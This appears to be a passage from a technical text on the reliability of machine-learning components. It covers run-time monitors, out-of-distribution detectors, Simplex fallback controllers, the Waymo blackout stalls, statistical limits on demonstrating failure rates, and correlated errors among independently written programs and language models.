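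A heat model can fit measured temperatures and still have the wrong parameters. Ségas and colleagues point out that doubling every heat source, heat capacity and thermal conductance in a model leaves its predicted temperatures unchanged. They therefore measured electrical power first to fix the scale. Their model then predicted motor temperatures to within 1 °C on average in runs not used for fitting, including runs on a second robot.

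Hardware tests should cover a few points on either side of the predicted boundary, where the simulator is least reliable. For a drone, the tester should fly over a net with added weights and a part-drained battery, starting on the safe side of the boundary. Each setting needs several flights, including at least one that lasts until the motors stop getting hotter. If the real drone saturates earlier than the simulated one, the tester corrects the model and repeats the search. A small number of flights gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. The most reliable policy that Bahnam and colleagues raced completed 38 of 43 flights, which is compatible with a true failure rate from 4 to 25%.

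## Detecting at run time that a limit has been crossed

Knowing where a machine starts to fail helps only if an onboard system can detect when it is getting close to that point. A run-time monitor runs alongside a system and signals when the system crosses a limit. The system then switches to a fallback, a simpler and better understood mode such as slowing down, hovering or landing.

### Limits that a sensor can check

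Limits on temperature, supply voltage, speed, rain and light are easy to check, because a sensor can measure each quantity and software can compare the reading with the written limit. Engineers can verify such a rule by reading it.

The alarm has to come early enough for the fallback to finish. If the drone needs at least 13.5 V to keep enough thrust, its battery loses 0.2 V during a one-minute landing, and a gust can lower the voltage by another 0.5 V, the alarm should go off at 14.2 V. With 10% extra weight, the minimum rises to 14.2 V and the alarm has to move to 14.9 V, so a single fixed threshold would be wrong for one of the two flights. The alarm should clear only at a somewhat higher voltage than the one that triggered it, or it will switch on and off as the reading fluctuates.

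*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes a run-time monitor for a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. The monitor compares the aircraft's position and orientation with a cone of normal approaches. The written limits also required clear daylight, a fully visible runway and distinctive runway markings, but the data contained no record of weather, so the monitor couldn't check it. Only 64% of the training pictures lay inside the cone, and the team removed the rest before training.

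### Limits set by the training data

An input can meet every written limit but be unlike anything in the training data, and the network can still fail on inputs that resemble that data. Dario and colleagues therefore separate monitors that check written operating conditions, monitors that check similarity to the training data, and monitors that look for signs of error inside the network or in its output. Most published "out-of-distribution detectors" mix the last two. They give each input a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. These detectors fall into four main families.

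**Output confidence.** A classifier turns its raw scores $z_k$ for the possible labels into shares that add up to 1, and the detector uses the largest share:

$$s(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Low confidence can be a sign of an unfamiliar input, but a network can also be confident about one, because its confidence only compares the labels it has. With two labels and raw scores of 6 and 1, the softmax confidence is 99.3%, whatever the picture shows. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network trained on cats and dogs that confidently labels an aeroplane as one of them. They tested 14 image networks with thresholds that let 95% of ordinary pictures through, and on average more than 60% of the outliers got through too. The scores also cause false alarms, because an ordinary picture with several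 objects in it gets low confidence.

**Distance in the network's features.** The later layers of a network turn an image into a list of numbers, its features $h(x)$. Engineers record the average features $\mu_c$ of each training class $c$ and their covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how the features normally vary together. The detector measures the distance to the nearest class:

$$d(x) = \min_c\, (h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

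Detecting unfamiliar inputs from a network's features works only if those features differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and training doesn't push a network to learn features it doesn't need for its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs, whose features largely overlapped with those of cats. The detector's AUROC, the usual measure, was 0.537. AUROC is the chance that a random outlier gets a more suspicious score than a random ordinary input, so guessing would give 0.5. Using only the features that best separated outliers from ordinary inputs raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on larger networks, but the best features were different for each kind of outlier, and the kind isn't known in advance.

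**Disagreement among several models.** Developers train $M$ networks separately and compare their outputs $p_m$. If $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ measures how spread out a prediction is and $\bar p$ is the average prediction, the disagreement is

$$D(x) = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

If one network gives 90% to "road" and another gives 90% to "water", $D$ is $0.693 - 0.325 = 0.368$. If both give 50% to each label, $D$ is zero because their predictions match, even though both are uncertain. Li and colleagues point out that models trained on more data agree more, even on outliers, so this detector can get worse as the networks improve. Running several networks also takes time.

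**Reconstruction error.** An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. If $E$ compresses and $G$ rebuilds, the error is

$$r(x) = \lVert x - G(E(x)) \rVert^2$$

An autoencoder trained on clear streets may rebuild an image of thick fog with lower error than one of a busy street in sunshine, because plain images are easy to rebuild. Its error can therefore miss a strange scene, even though such scenes should be rebuilt badly. Li and colleagues found a related failure in a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images like those it was trained on. Its denoising error did not separate outliers from ordinary pictures.

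### How well they work

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors, one of each kind, on 2,212 synthetic runway pictures that the network had not seen. The likeness monitor compared each picture's brightness, colour saturation, edges and overall complexity with the range in the training set. The error monitor stored the range of internal values the network produced during correct detections and rejected anything outside it. Without a monitor, the network was wrong on 20.2% of pictures.

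| Monitor | Pictures rejected | Errors caught, as a share of all pictures | Errors caught by rejecting as many at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach cone | 20.5% | 4.6% | 4.1% |
| Likeness to training pictures | 19.1% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Signs of error in the network | 10.6% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 9.7% | 8.2% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors together caught about half the errors. The last column, which follows from their figures, is less encouraging because the monitors rejected two in five pictures, and rejecting that many at random would have caught nearly as many errors. Only the error monitor did clearly better than chance. The team considers the loss of usable pictures too high for safety-critical use.

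The monitors ranked differently on damaged pictures. With the mildest artificial noise, the likeness monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting 99.8% of pictures, including the 68% that the network had read correctly. The network misread 31.9% of pictures, but the error monitor caught errors on only 3.9% of all pictures. With a moderate frosted blur, the likeness monitor missed most errors as well. Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate in such conditions because they are rare, which is reasonable only if the aircraft can land without the network.

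*ODP-Bench* (2025) shows a similar gap between artificial and real changes. It compares ten methods that estimate a network's accuracy on new data without the right answers, using 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. The methods worked on some shifts, such as synthetic corruption, but not across complex real ones. *SAFECAST* (2026) reports that failure detectors for robot arms warned late or not at all when developers had calibrated them only under the original conditions. Calibrating them with deliberately altered scenes and instructions helped.

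*Lost in Fog* (2026) tests a driving model that explains its decisions in words. When mild noise was added to the picture, a change in the explanation flagged 78.7% of the unsafe changes in the planned path, with false alarms on 4.1% of the safe ones. However, the method needs a clean copy of the same picture for comparison, which a car on the road does not have. It also missed many more unsafe changes when the picture was severely damaged.

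Even a correct alarm may not indicate what to do. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that common detectors give different kinds of unusual input nearly the same scores. A drone should respond differently to a dirty lens and to an unfamiliar landscape, so choosing a fallback requires information beyond the score.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose conditions are outside the limits 0.1% of the time, and a monitor catches 95% of those moments and gives a false alarm in 5% of the others. In a million moments, 1,000 are outside the limits and the monitor catches 950 of them. The other 999,000 produce 49,950 false alarms. Only 950 of 50,900 alarms are true, or 1.9%. In general, if the share of moments outside the limits is $\pi$, the share caught $c$ and the false-alarm rate $f$, then

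$$P(\text{outside} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1-\pi) f}$$

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be true. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely increase the share of alarms that are true.

The same monitor is far more useful when fog is common. If the drone spends 30% of a morning in fog, 89% of the alarms are true. A forecast or humidity reading that indicates fog can therefore make an alarm more credible without any change to the detector.

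AUROC doesn't show this problem because it doesn't depend on how rare the outliers are. The best detector in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) had an AUROC of 0.95 but an average precision of only about 0.2. Average precision is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over possible thresholds.

### Waiting for more evidence

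A monitor can require more evidence before it raises an alarm. The figures in the table use the same 0.1% of moments, assuming that mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Outside moments caught | False alarms | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, one check | 95% | 5% | 1.9% |
| Two different monitors agree | 90% | 0.25% | 27% |
| One monitor, three checks in a row | 86% | 0.0125% | 87% |

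Consecutive checks are unlikely to be independent. For example, low sun that triggers a false alarm in one frame will probably trigger one in the next. If one false alarm in ten lasts for three checks, only about 14% of alarms are true. Different monitors are less likely to make the same mistake. Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), checks whether a robot's planned movements stay consistent over time, and separately uses a model to judge from video whether the task is progressing. Combining these signals reduces false alarms only if Sentinel requires both to raise an alarm. If either is enough, as in the runway test, it catches more failures but the false alarms add up.

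Waiting costs time. Three checks a second apart delay the alarm by two seconds, in which a drone at 5 m/s flies 10 m. A method called CUSUM uses the time better by letting strong evidence count for more than weak evidence:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{g(\epsilon_t)}{f(\epsilon_t)}\right)$$

Here $\epsilon_t$ is the latest measured error, $f$ is the usual distribution of errors, and $g$ is their distribution outside the limits. Errors more likely under $g$ than under $f$ raise $S$, and those more likely under $f$ lower it, but never below zero. The alarm goes off when $S$ reaches a threshold. If errors average 1 within the limits and 2 outside them, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, $S$ gains 0.5 per step on average after the limit is crossed, and takes about ten steps to reach a threshold of 5.

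Guo and Su applied this to software that predicts where other road users will go. The car can measure the prediction error a moment later by seeing where they went. Normal errors are larger at a busy crossing than on a motorway, so Guo and Su used a different threshold for each. With about 3.5% false alarms, the detection delay was 8.2 steps when the detector had the exact distribution of errors after the change, and 12.4 steps without it. If a step lasted half a second, a car at 50 km/h would cover 57 to 86 m before the alarm. The shifts were small artificial changes to recorded paths, so delays in real bad weather may differ.

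Some changes happen too fast for any rule that waits before responding. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) contrasts a lighting failure in a warehouse with the slow growth of plants around a farm robot, and recommends monitoring over several time spans. The response can also have stages. A single weak alarm might only slow a drone down, which does little harm if the alarm is false, while a persistent alarm makes it land.

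### Handing control to a simpler controller

Operators can tolerate many more false alarms if each one causes only a few seconds of safe but less capable flight. The Simplex architecture, a form of run-time assurance, uses this idea. A monitor switches between an unverified high-performance controller and a simple, verified one. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Simplex was originally meant for testing new controllers safely on critical systems, and the learned controller now takes the place of the new one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the simple controller only has to keep the machine safe and doesn't have to match the other's abilities.

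The monitor needs a switching condition. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the recoverable region, the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the machine safe, and let $\Delta$ be the time between decisions. The learned controller may stay in charge only if

$$\text{Reach}(x, \Delta) \subseteq \mathcal{R}$$

where $\text{Reach}(x,\Delta)$ contains every state that the machine could get into from its present state $x$ before the next decision, whatever the learned controller commands.

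The example drone is descending at 5 m/s, with a decision every 0.1 seconds. In the worst case considered here, the policy turns the motors off for one 0.1-second interval, during which the drone falls 0.55 m and speeds up to 6 m/s. The simple controller then needs 1.8 m to stop on a full battery, or 4.7 m at 14.0 V. The monitor must therefore switch to the simple controller below 2.4 m on a full battery and below 5.2 m at 14.0 V. With this monitor, the policy trained only at full charge, which starts to brake at 1.3 m, would no longer hit the ground.

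This rule will often take over when the policy would have been fine, because it allows for the worst command rather than the likely one. A less cautious rule needs more computation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) distinguishes formulas prepared in advance, safety proofs carried out during operation, and stored approximations of the recoverable region.

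Switching back too soon can make the machine switch repeatedly between controllers, which can be unstable even if each controller is stable alone. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore requires a minimum time under the safe controller before switching back.

The guarantee depends on a correct estimate of the machine's state. If low sun corrupts the camera's estimate of height, the monitor and the safe controller both receive the same wrong height, so they need a separate height sensor. A verified controller also can't avoid a cable that the perception network has missed.

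The strongest evidence from aircraft concerns human pilots. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system calculates when a pull-up is about to become impossible and then performs the pull-up itself. It waits that long so that pilots flying low on purpose don't switch it off. It has saved several pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness. These rescues support the switching principle, but the evidence for learned controllers is thinner. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* works through two applications and finds that each needs its own switching rule.

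### When no safe state exists

A Simplex design assumes that the recoverable region isn't empty. A drone whose thrust has fallen below its weight has no such region, and neither does an aircraft with no runway in reach. Even a car that can always stop may stop somewhere dangerous.

Designers can list a drone's fallbacks in order of what they need. Flying home needs battery, working motors and navigation. Landing nearby needs less battery but a clear patch of ground, and a parachute needs only height. The monitor has to warn while each option is still available, so the drone should turn for home well before it reaches the voltage at which it must land. If none of these options is left, the drone can only crash where it will do the least harm, for example away from people. If no fallback would work in the expected conditions, the safe decision is not to take off.

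### A fallback that every car needed at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop and sometimes to ask a remote worker for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog, and cars waited in the road for answers.

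City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. One car can stop several times, so this figure doesn't support some reports' claim of more than 1,500 separate cars. There was about one long stop for every four or five of the 7,000 successful crossings, though some of the stops may have happened elsewhere. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, says at least three cars hindered emergency services and one ambulance was delayed 40 minutes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo.

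The company had about 70 remote workers for some 3,000 cars across the country, which can be plenty on a normal day. Suppose, with invented figures, that each request takes one minute and that 1,000 cars each ask once an hour. About 17 requests then arrive per minute, and 70 workers handle them easily. If the cars meet so many dark signals that each asks after every five minutes of driving, the workers can still answer only 70 requests a minute. Each car then completes a cycle of driving and waiting only once every 14.3 minutes, driving for five minutes and standing still for more than nine. At any moment, about 650 cars are stopped.

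The fleet goes from having no queue to being mostly stationary without any car behaving differently, which fits Waymo's testimony. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the cars coped early in the blackout and that requests overloaded the remote staff as the evening went on. Requesting remote help when confidence is low is a sensible rule for one car, but it failed because the power cut lowered confidence across the whole fleet at once. This was a common-cause failure, much like that of the Virginia data centres that all left the grid after the same three voltage dips. Stanford CIS noted that stopped cars also blocked one another. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

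CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* says that the cars lost contact when the mobile network failed, a cause that Waymo's own account doesn't mention. Both accounts could be true, since a power cut can increase the number of requests and weaken the network that carries them.

Waymo also had no quick way to stop service. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026) reports that the company was still serving passengers at 4 p.m. and paused at 6 p.m. By then the mayor had texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine. A useful test would simulate the whole fleet encountering dark traffic signals at once, with the actual number of remote workers and a degraded network, because testing one car at one dark signal would not have exposed these problems.

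Waymo says it has since given its cars information about regional outages so that they cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out, and has revised its emergency procedures and staffing. At a city hearing in March 2026, it declined to say how many workers it had added. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Since July 2026, a California law has required operators to let emergency crews reach a person within 30 seconds, but it doesn't set how quickly a waiting car must get an answer.

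The changes did not end the stalls. After gridlock involving Waymo cars on 4 July, the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, Waymo cars caused traffic backups during flooding, and the company then withdrew its whole San Francisco fleet before the next storms (Barmann, *Monday Morning Headlines*, 2026). Withdrawing early avoids the queue for remote help, but it only works for events that can be forecast, which excludes substation fires and earthquakes.

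## Which hardware reliability methods carry over to learned components

A hardware reliability method carries over to a learned component only as far as the component meets the method's assumptions. Several methods depend on differences between units. Chips leave the factory slightly different and age at their own pace, so they rarely fail together. In a cluster of 10,000 accelerators, a few fail this week and a few others next month. Copies of a trained network don't have these differences, so they can fail together, much as Waymo's cars all stalled because they followed the same rule. Other methods depend on wear, or on a measurable stress such as heat.

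### Failure rates and failure-free hours

A chip's failure rate counts how often chips of that kind break, but a trained network doesn't break. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made this point about ordinary software in 1993. Its faults are present from the first day, and nothing wears out. But the inputs arrive unpredictably, so the errors do too. If a program handles $K$ inputs an hour and fails on each with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $t$ hours is

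$$P = 1 - e^{-Kpt}$$

Engineers use the same formula for a chip with a constant failure rate, and here the rate is $Kp$. The formula carries over, but $p$ depends on the mix of inputs, so the rate reflects both the component and its surroundings. A drone's network might fail once in 10,000 hours over farmland and once in 50 hours over a harbour with the same weights.

To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below $\lambda$, a tester needs about $3/\lambda$ hours without a failure, which is the $3/p$ rule applied to time. Showing that a drone fails less than once per million hours would take about three million failure-free hours, or 342 years of continuous flight by one drone.

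| Claim: fewer than one failure per | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 drones flying 8 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 4 days |
| 1 million hours | 3 million | Just over a year |
| 1 billion hours | 3 billion | About 1,000 years |

One failure during the trial raises the second requirement from 3 million hours to 4.7 million, and two failures raise it to 6.3 million.

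Identical copies are an advantage here because every hour flown by any of the 1,000 drones is evidence about the same network. But the flying conditions have to resemble those in service. A thousand drones flying for an hour over the same field on the same sunny afternoon provide much less evidence than a thousand flight hours spread over a year and a country.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the limit in another way. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program, and then sees it run for $t_0$ hours without failure, should expect it to survive another $t$ hours with probability

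$$R = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After three million hours without a failure, the chance of another million without one is 75%, and the chance of another three million is 50%. Butler and Finelli used the aircraft target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, it would take about 10 billion hours to see one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

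Both papers concluded that testing alone can't establish such low rates. Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, described how people had responded. Some engineers rejected probabilities for design faults altogether. Others argued that because nobody could demonstrate the required rate, it was right to certify aircraft software without demonstrating it. Many cited the 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit of about one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, but it set no such limit. The lowest rate a tester can demonstrate depends on the system and the budget. Ashmore argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case.

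Computers have also become cheap enough to simulate very long tests. Littlewood and Strigini accept this, but point out that confidence in the results then depends on the simulator and on whatever judges the answers. This is a serious concern for learned controllers, because simulators tend to overestimate performance near the limit.

### What retraining does to the evidence

If the drone's developers retrain the network every month, 1,000 drones will fly each version for a total of about 240,000 hours. At best, that is enough to show a failure rate below one per 80,000 hours, so no version would stay in service long enough to support the claim of one per million.

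Operating hours from successive versions of a learned component cannot simply be added together. Littlewood and Strigini considered the same problem with software repairs. A repair can introduce a new fault of any severity, so only a long run of the repaired program restores confidence. Retraining is a more extreme case, since it can change every weight at once. A good record with earlier releases helps a little. By their formula, if all $n$ earlier products of a method met the target, the next one does so with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After nine good releases, the tenth still has about a 9% chance of missing the target.

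Developers can recover some of the evidence by replaying recorded inputs. They can run a new perception network on every image the old one processed, and people need to check only the images where the two disagree. This check misses mistakes that both versions make. Replay doesn't work for a controller, because its commands change what the drone encounters next.

Doubt about a claimed failure rate can raise a cautious estimate far above that rate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) treats this uncertainty formally. If someone is 95% sure that a component fails less than once in a million uses, but knows nothing about its failure rate if that belief is wrong, the most cautious assumption is that the component would then always fail. This gives an estimated failure probability of about 5%.

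### One correct answer and consistent correct answers

Most published accuracy figures for language models come from a single attempt at each question. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) also measured consistency. Their 544 questions are easy for people, such as listing the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. They come in families of four close variants, and the team ran each question repeatedly on 18 models.

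The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. All 18 models scored lower when they had to be consistent than when one success was enough, by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped far less with visual perception than with text.

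A single-try score resembles the "typical" value in a data sheet. The consistent score, which is lower, is more relevant to an engineer who needs a guaranteed minimum. Neither score measures how often models fail in ordinary use, because the test kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had answered incorrectly. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that models improved significantly on the test over the previous six months.

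### Accelerated tests and burn-in

An accelerated test needs a known law that links stress to life, such as the Arrhenius formula for heat. No such law is known for inputs. With one, engineers could calculate, for example, that a network has as many failures in one hour of thick fog as in 50 hours of clear air. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody knew how to describe the stress an environment puts on a program well enough to predict the program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. More recently, in street-scene tests by Agnihotri and colleagues, networks' scores in artificial fog accounted for only 12% of the variation in their scores in real fog.

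Testers can still save time by skipping the waiting. Butler and Finelli calculate the expected test time as

$$D = \frac{R\,K\,t}{P}$$

where $R$ is the time to test one input, $K$ the number of inputs per hour in service, $t$ the length of a mission and $P$ the allowed probability of failure. Here are their results for a tenth of a second per test and the aircraft target:

| Inputs in service | Expected test time |
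|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 32 years |
| 1 a day | 1.3 years |

The saving is very large for a program that makes one decision a day but disappears for a drone controller that acts many times a second. It also disappears if checking an answer takes longer than producing it, as it does when a person has to label the picture.

Another valid shortcut is to test only unusual events. If a drone meets a sudden gust once every ten flying hours, 1,000 simulated gusts are as many as it would meet in 10,000 hours. The tester must know how often gusts occur and must assume that nothing goes wrong between them. This method relies on a count of known events rather than a law of ageing, so it provides no evidence about events that nobody thought to include.

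Burn-in works because some parts are weaker than others and fail early under stress. A network has no weak copies to discard, because if a developer ran 1,000 copies of it on the same inputs, either all of them would fail or none would. The chips that run the network still need burn-in.

Debugging is the closest equivalent, but its returns diminish. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from tests of a command-and-control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause failures most often appear first, and those that remain rarely cause them. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. If a developer adds failed test cases to the training data, success on those cases no longer gives much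 evidence about new inputs.

### Redundancy among independently written programs

When three flight computers vote, the two working ones can outvote one that breaks. If each fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, two or more fail together only 0.03% of the time. Three computers running the same network get this protection against chip faults, but voting can't catch the network's own mistakes because all three computers make them.

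An obvious remedy is to use three different programs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of this idea. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program from one specification without consulting each other. Every version had to pass 200 random tests before it ran on a million more, and a well-tested 28th program supplied the right answers.

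Six of the versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 127 such tests would be expected if their failures were unrelated, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight versions failed together. Students at different universities made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases, and others overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a line.

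Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one small program. They said that multiple versions help less than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that they are useless. Supporters of the method objected, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing the work.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. It used the original specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against 115 expected. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The two circles differ when the points form an obtuse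 triangle. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence to date for the method, but most of the gain comes from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would be 173. About a third of the groups failed at least once, and those groups failed about 416 times each. Voting removed the circle mistake completely unless two of the three programs shared it, in which case nearly all of it remained.

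Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested voting among LLM-generated programs on 224 programming problems with 12 models. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91. If the programs had failed independently, the share could have reached roughly 0.95. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt.

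### Different models, same wrong answers

Models that answer questions directly also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where two models were both wrong. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven leading AI models that can read both images and text on 32 difficult cases from real patients. All seven failed the same 11 cases. The set also included 11 multiple-choice cases, not necessarily the same ones, and a majority of the models chose the same wrong option on nine of them.

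| What was compared | Expected if mistakes were unrelated | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson: inputs on which two or more of 27 programs failed | 127 | 1,255 |
| Ron and colleagues: the same for 48 AI-written programs | 115 | 429 |
| Kim and colleagues: two models, both wrong, choose the same answer (71 models) | 33% | 60% |
| Kim and colleagues: the same for 349 models and questions with more options | 13% | 42% |
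| *ClinEdge*: two systems get the same verdict on a case | 67% | 74% |

Kim and colleagues assume in their expected figures that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true. Part of the agreement therefore comes from the questions and would appear among people too. Whatever the cause, shared errors are a problem for an operator who relies on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them, so the problem may not shrink as models improve.

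Littlewood and Strigini explain that even truly independent developers produce programs that fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of pictures are hard, and two unrelated networks each misread half of the hard ones and none of the rest. Each network fails on 0.5% of pictures, so if their failures were statistically independent, both would fail on 0.0025%. They actually both fail on 0.25%, 100 times as often. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, has many such hard items. On 16% of its questions, eight models all failed in each of three runs.

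The size of the effect is uncertain. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) measured the correlation between models from six companies in which questions they answered correctly. It was 0.43 with the original grading and 0.21 after a provisional review of the grades. An error in the answer key can inflate the correlation because it marks every model that answers that question correctly as wrong.

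*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) shows what correlation does to a vote. In its simplest case, the models share one fate a fraction $\rho$ of the time and are independent otherwise. If each fails with probability $\varepsilon$, a vote among $N$ models fails with probability

$$E_N = \rho\,\varepsilon + (1-\rho)\,B_N$$

where $B_N$ is the chance that most of $N$ independent models fail. Adding models shrinks $B_N$ but leaves $\rho\,\varepsilon$ unchanged. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%:

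| Correlation $\rho$ | Three models | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| 0.2 | 0.22% | 0.20% |
| 0.4 | 0.42% | 0.40% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 removes most of the benefit, and the fourth and fifth models add almost nothing.

Voting can also be less accurate than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but on average 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

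Asking one model several times is weaker still. In *Seeing the Invisible* (2026), a test of how models interpret radio signals, open models gave the same wrong answer in all four tries on 25.2% of questions, and proprietary models did so on 8.1%.

Comparing two models is more useful than voting if the system has a safe way to stop. Swedish railways used two signalling programs in the 1980s and switched the lights to red when the programs disagreed. Such a comparison would catch every case in which only one model is wrong, but the first figure from Kim and colleagues implies that it would miss 60% of the cases in which both are wrong, because the models give the same wrong answer.

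### Sensors that fail for different reasons

Assuming independent failures is much better justified for diverse sensors than for diverse models, because the sensors' failures have different physical causes. Fog shortens a lidar's range but barely affects radar. Low sun can blind a camera but has no effect on a barometer. An engineer can list the conditions that disable each sensor and check which appear on more than one list, but nobody can do this for two networks' mistakes.

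Some conditions affect several sensors at once. A drop in battery voltage can disturb all of them, and heavy rain affects cameras, lidar and radar to different degrees. Designers can also lose the benefit of using different sensors by passing all the signals to one network, whose mistakes then become a common cause of failure. During training, such a network may come to rely on the camera and largely ignore the radar. Testers can check for this by blocking each sensor in turn and measuring how many obstacles the system still finds. A simple rule outside the network, such as braking whenever the radar detects a solid object close ahead, keeps some of the independence but causes more false stops.

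### Failure mode analysis

An engineer analyzing a circuit board lists every part, the ways it can fail, and what each failure does to the system. For example, if a capacitor shorts, the power supply collapses and the camera shuts off. This method requires parts with known functions and a few known ways of failing, but nobody can say what most of a neural network's millions of weights do. Calculating a system's reliability from its parts has a similar weakness in ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini note that such models usually assume the program moves between its modules as the designer planned, so they leave out the designer's mistakes.

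The analysis still works if the engineer treats the network as a single part and lists its wrong outputs. A drone's obstacle detector can miss an obstacle, report one that isn't there, misjudge the distance, answer too late, or keep repeating its last answer. The engineer can trace the effects of each error through the rest of the drone. A repeated answer, for example, looks normal to the flight computer until the drone reaches the obstacle, so the detector's output needs a time stamp.

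Engineers have to measure error frequencies by testing, and tests show that errors cluster. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, most faults were in two of the program's 15 conditions, both of which required the same circle calculation. In *HumanSightBench*, counting was the weakest ability, and no model scored above 27.5% on it. Models with similar total scores had different weak points, and a model with a higher total could be worse at a particular skill. Engineers therefore have to redo the list of weak points for each new model. The hard parts of the task change less between models, so they are a better starting point.

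### Derating and testing to failure

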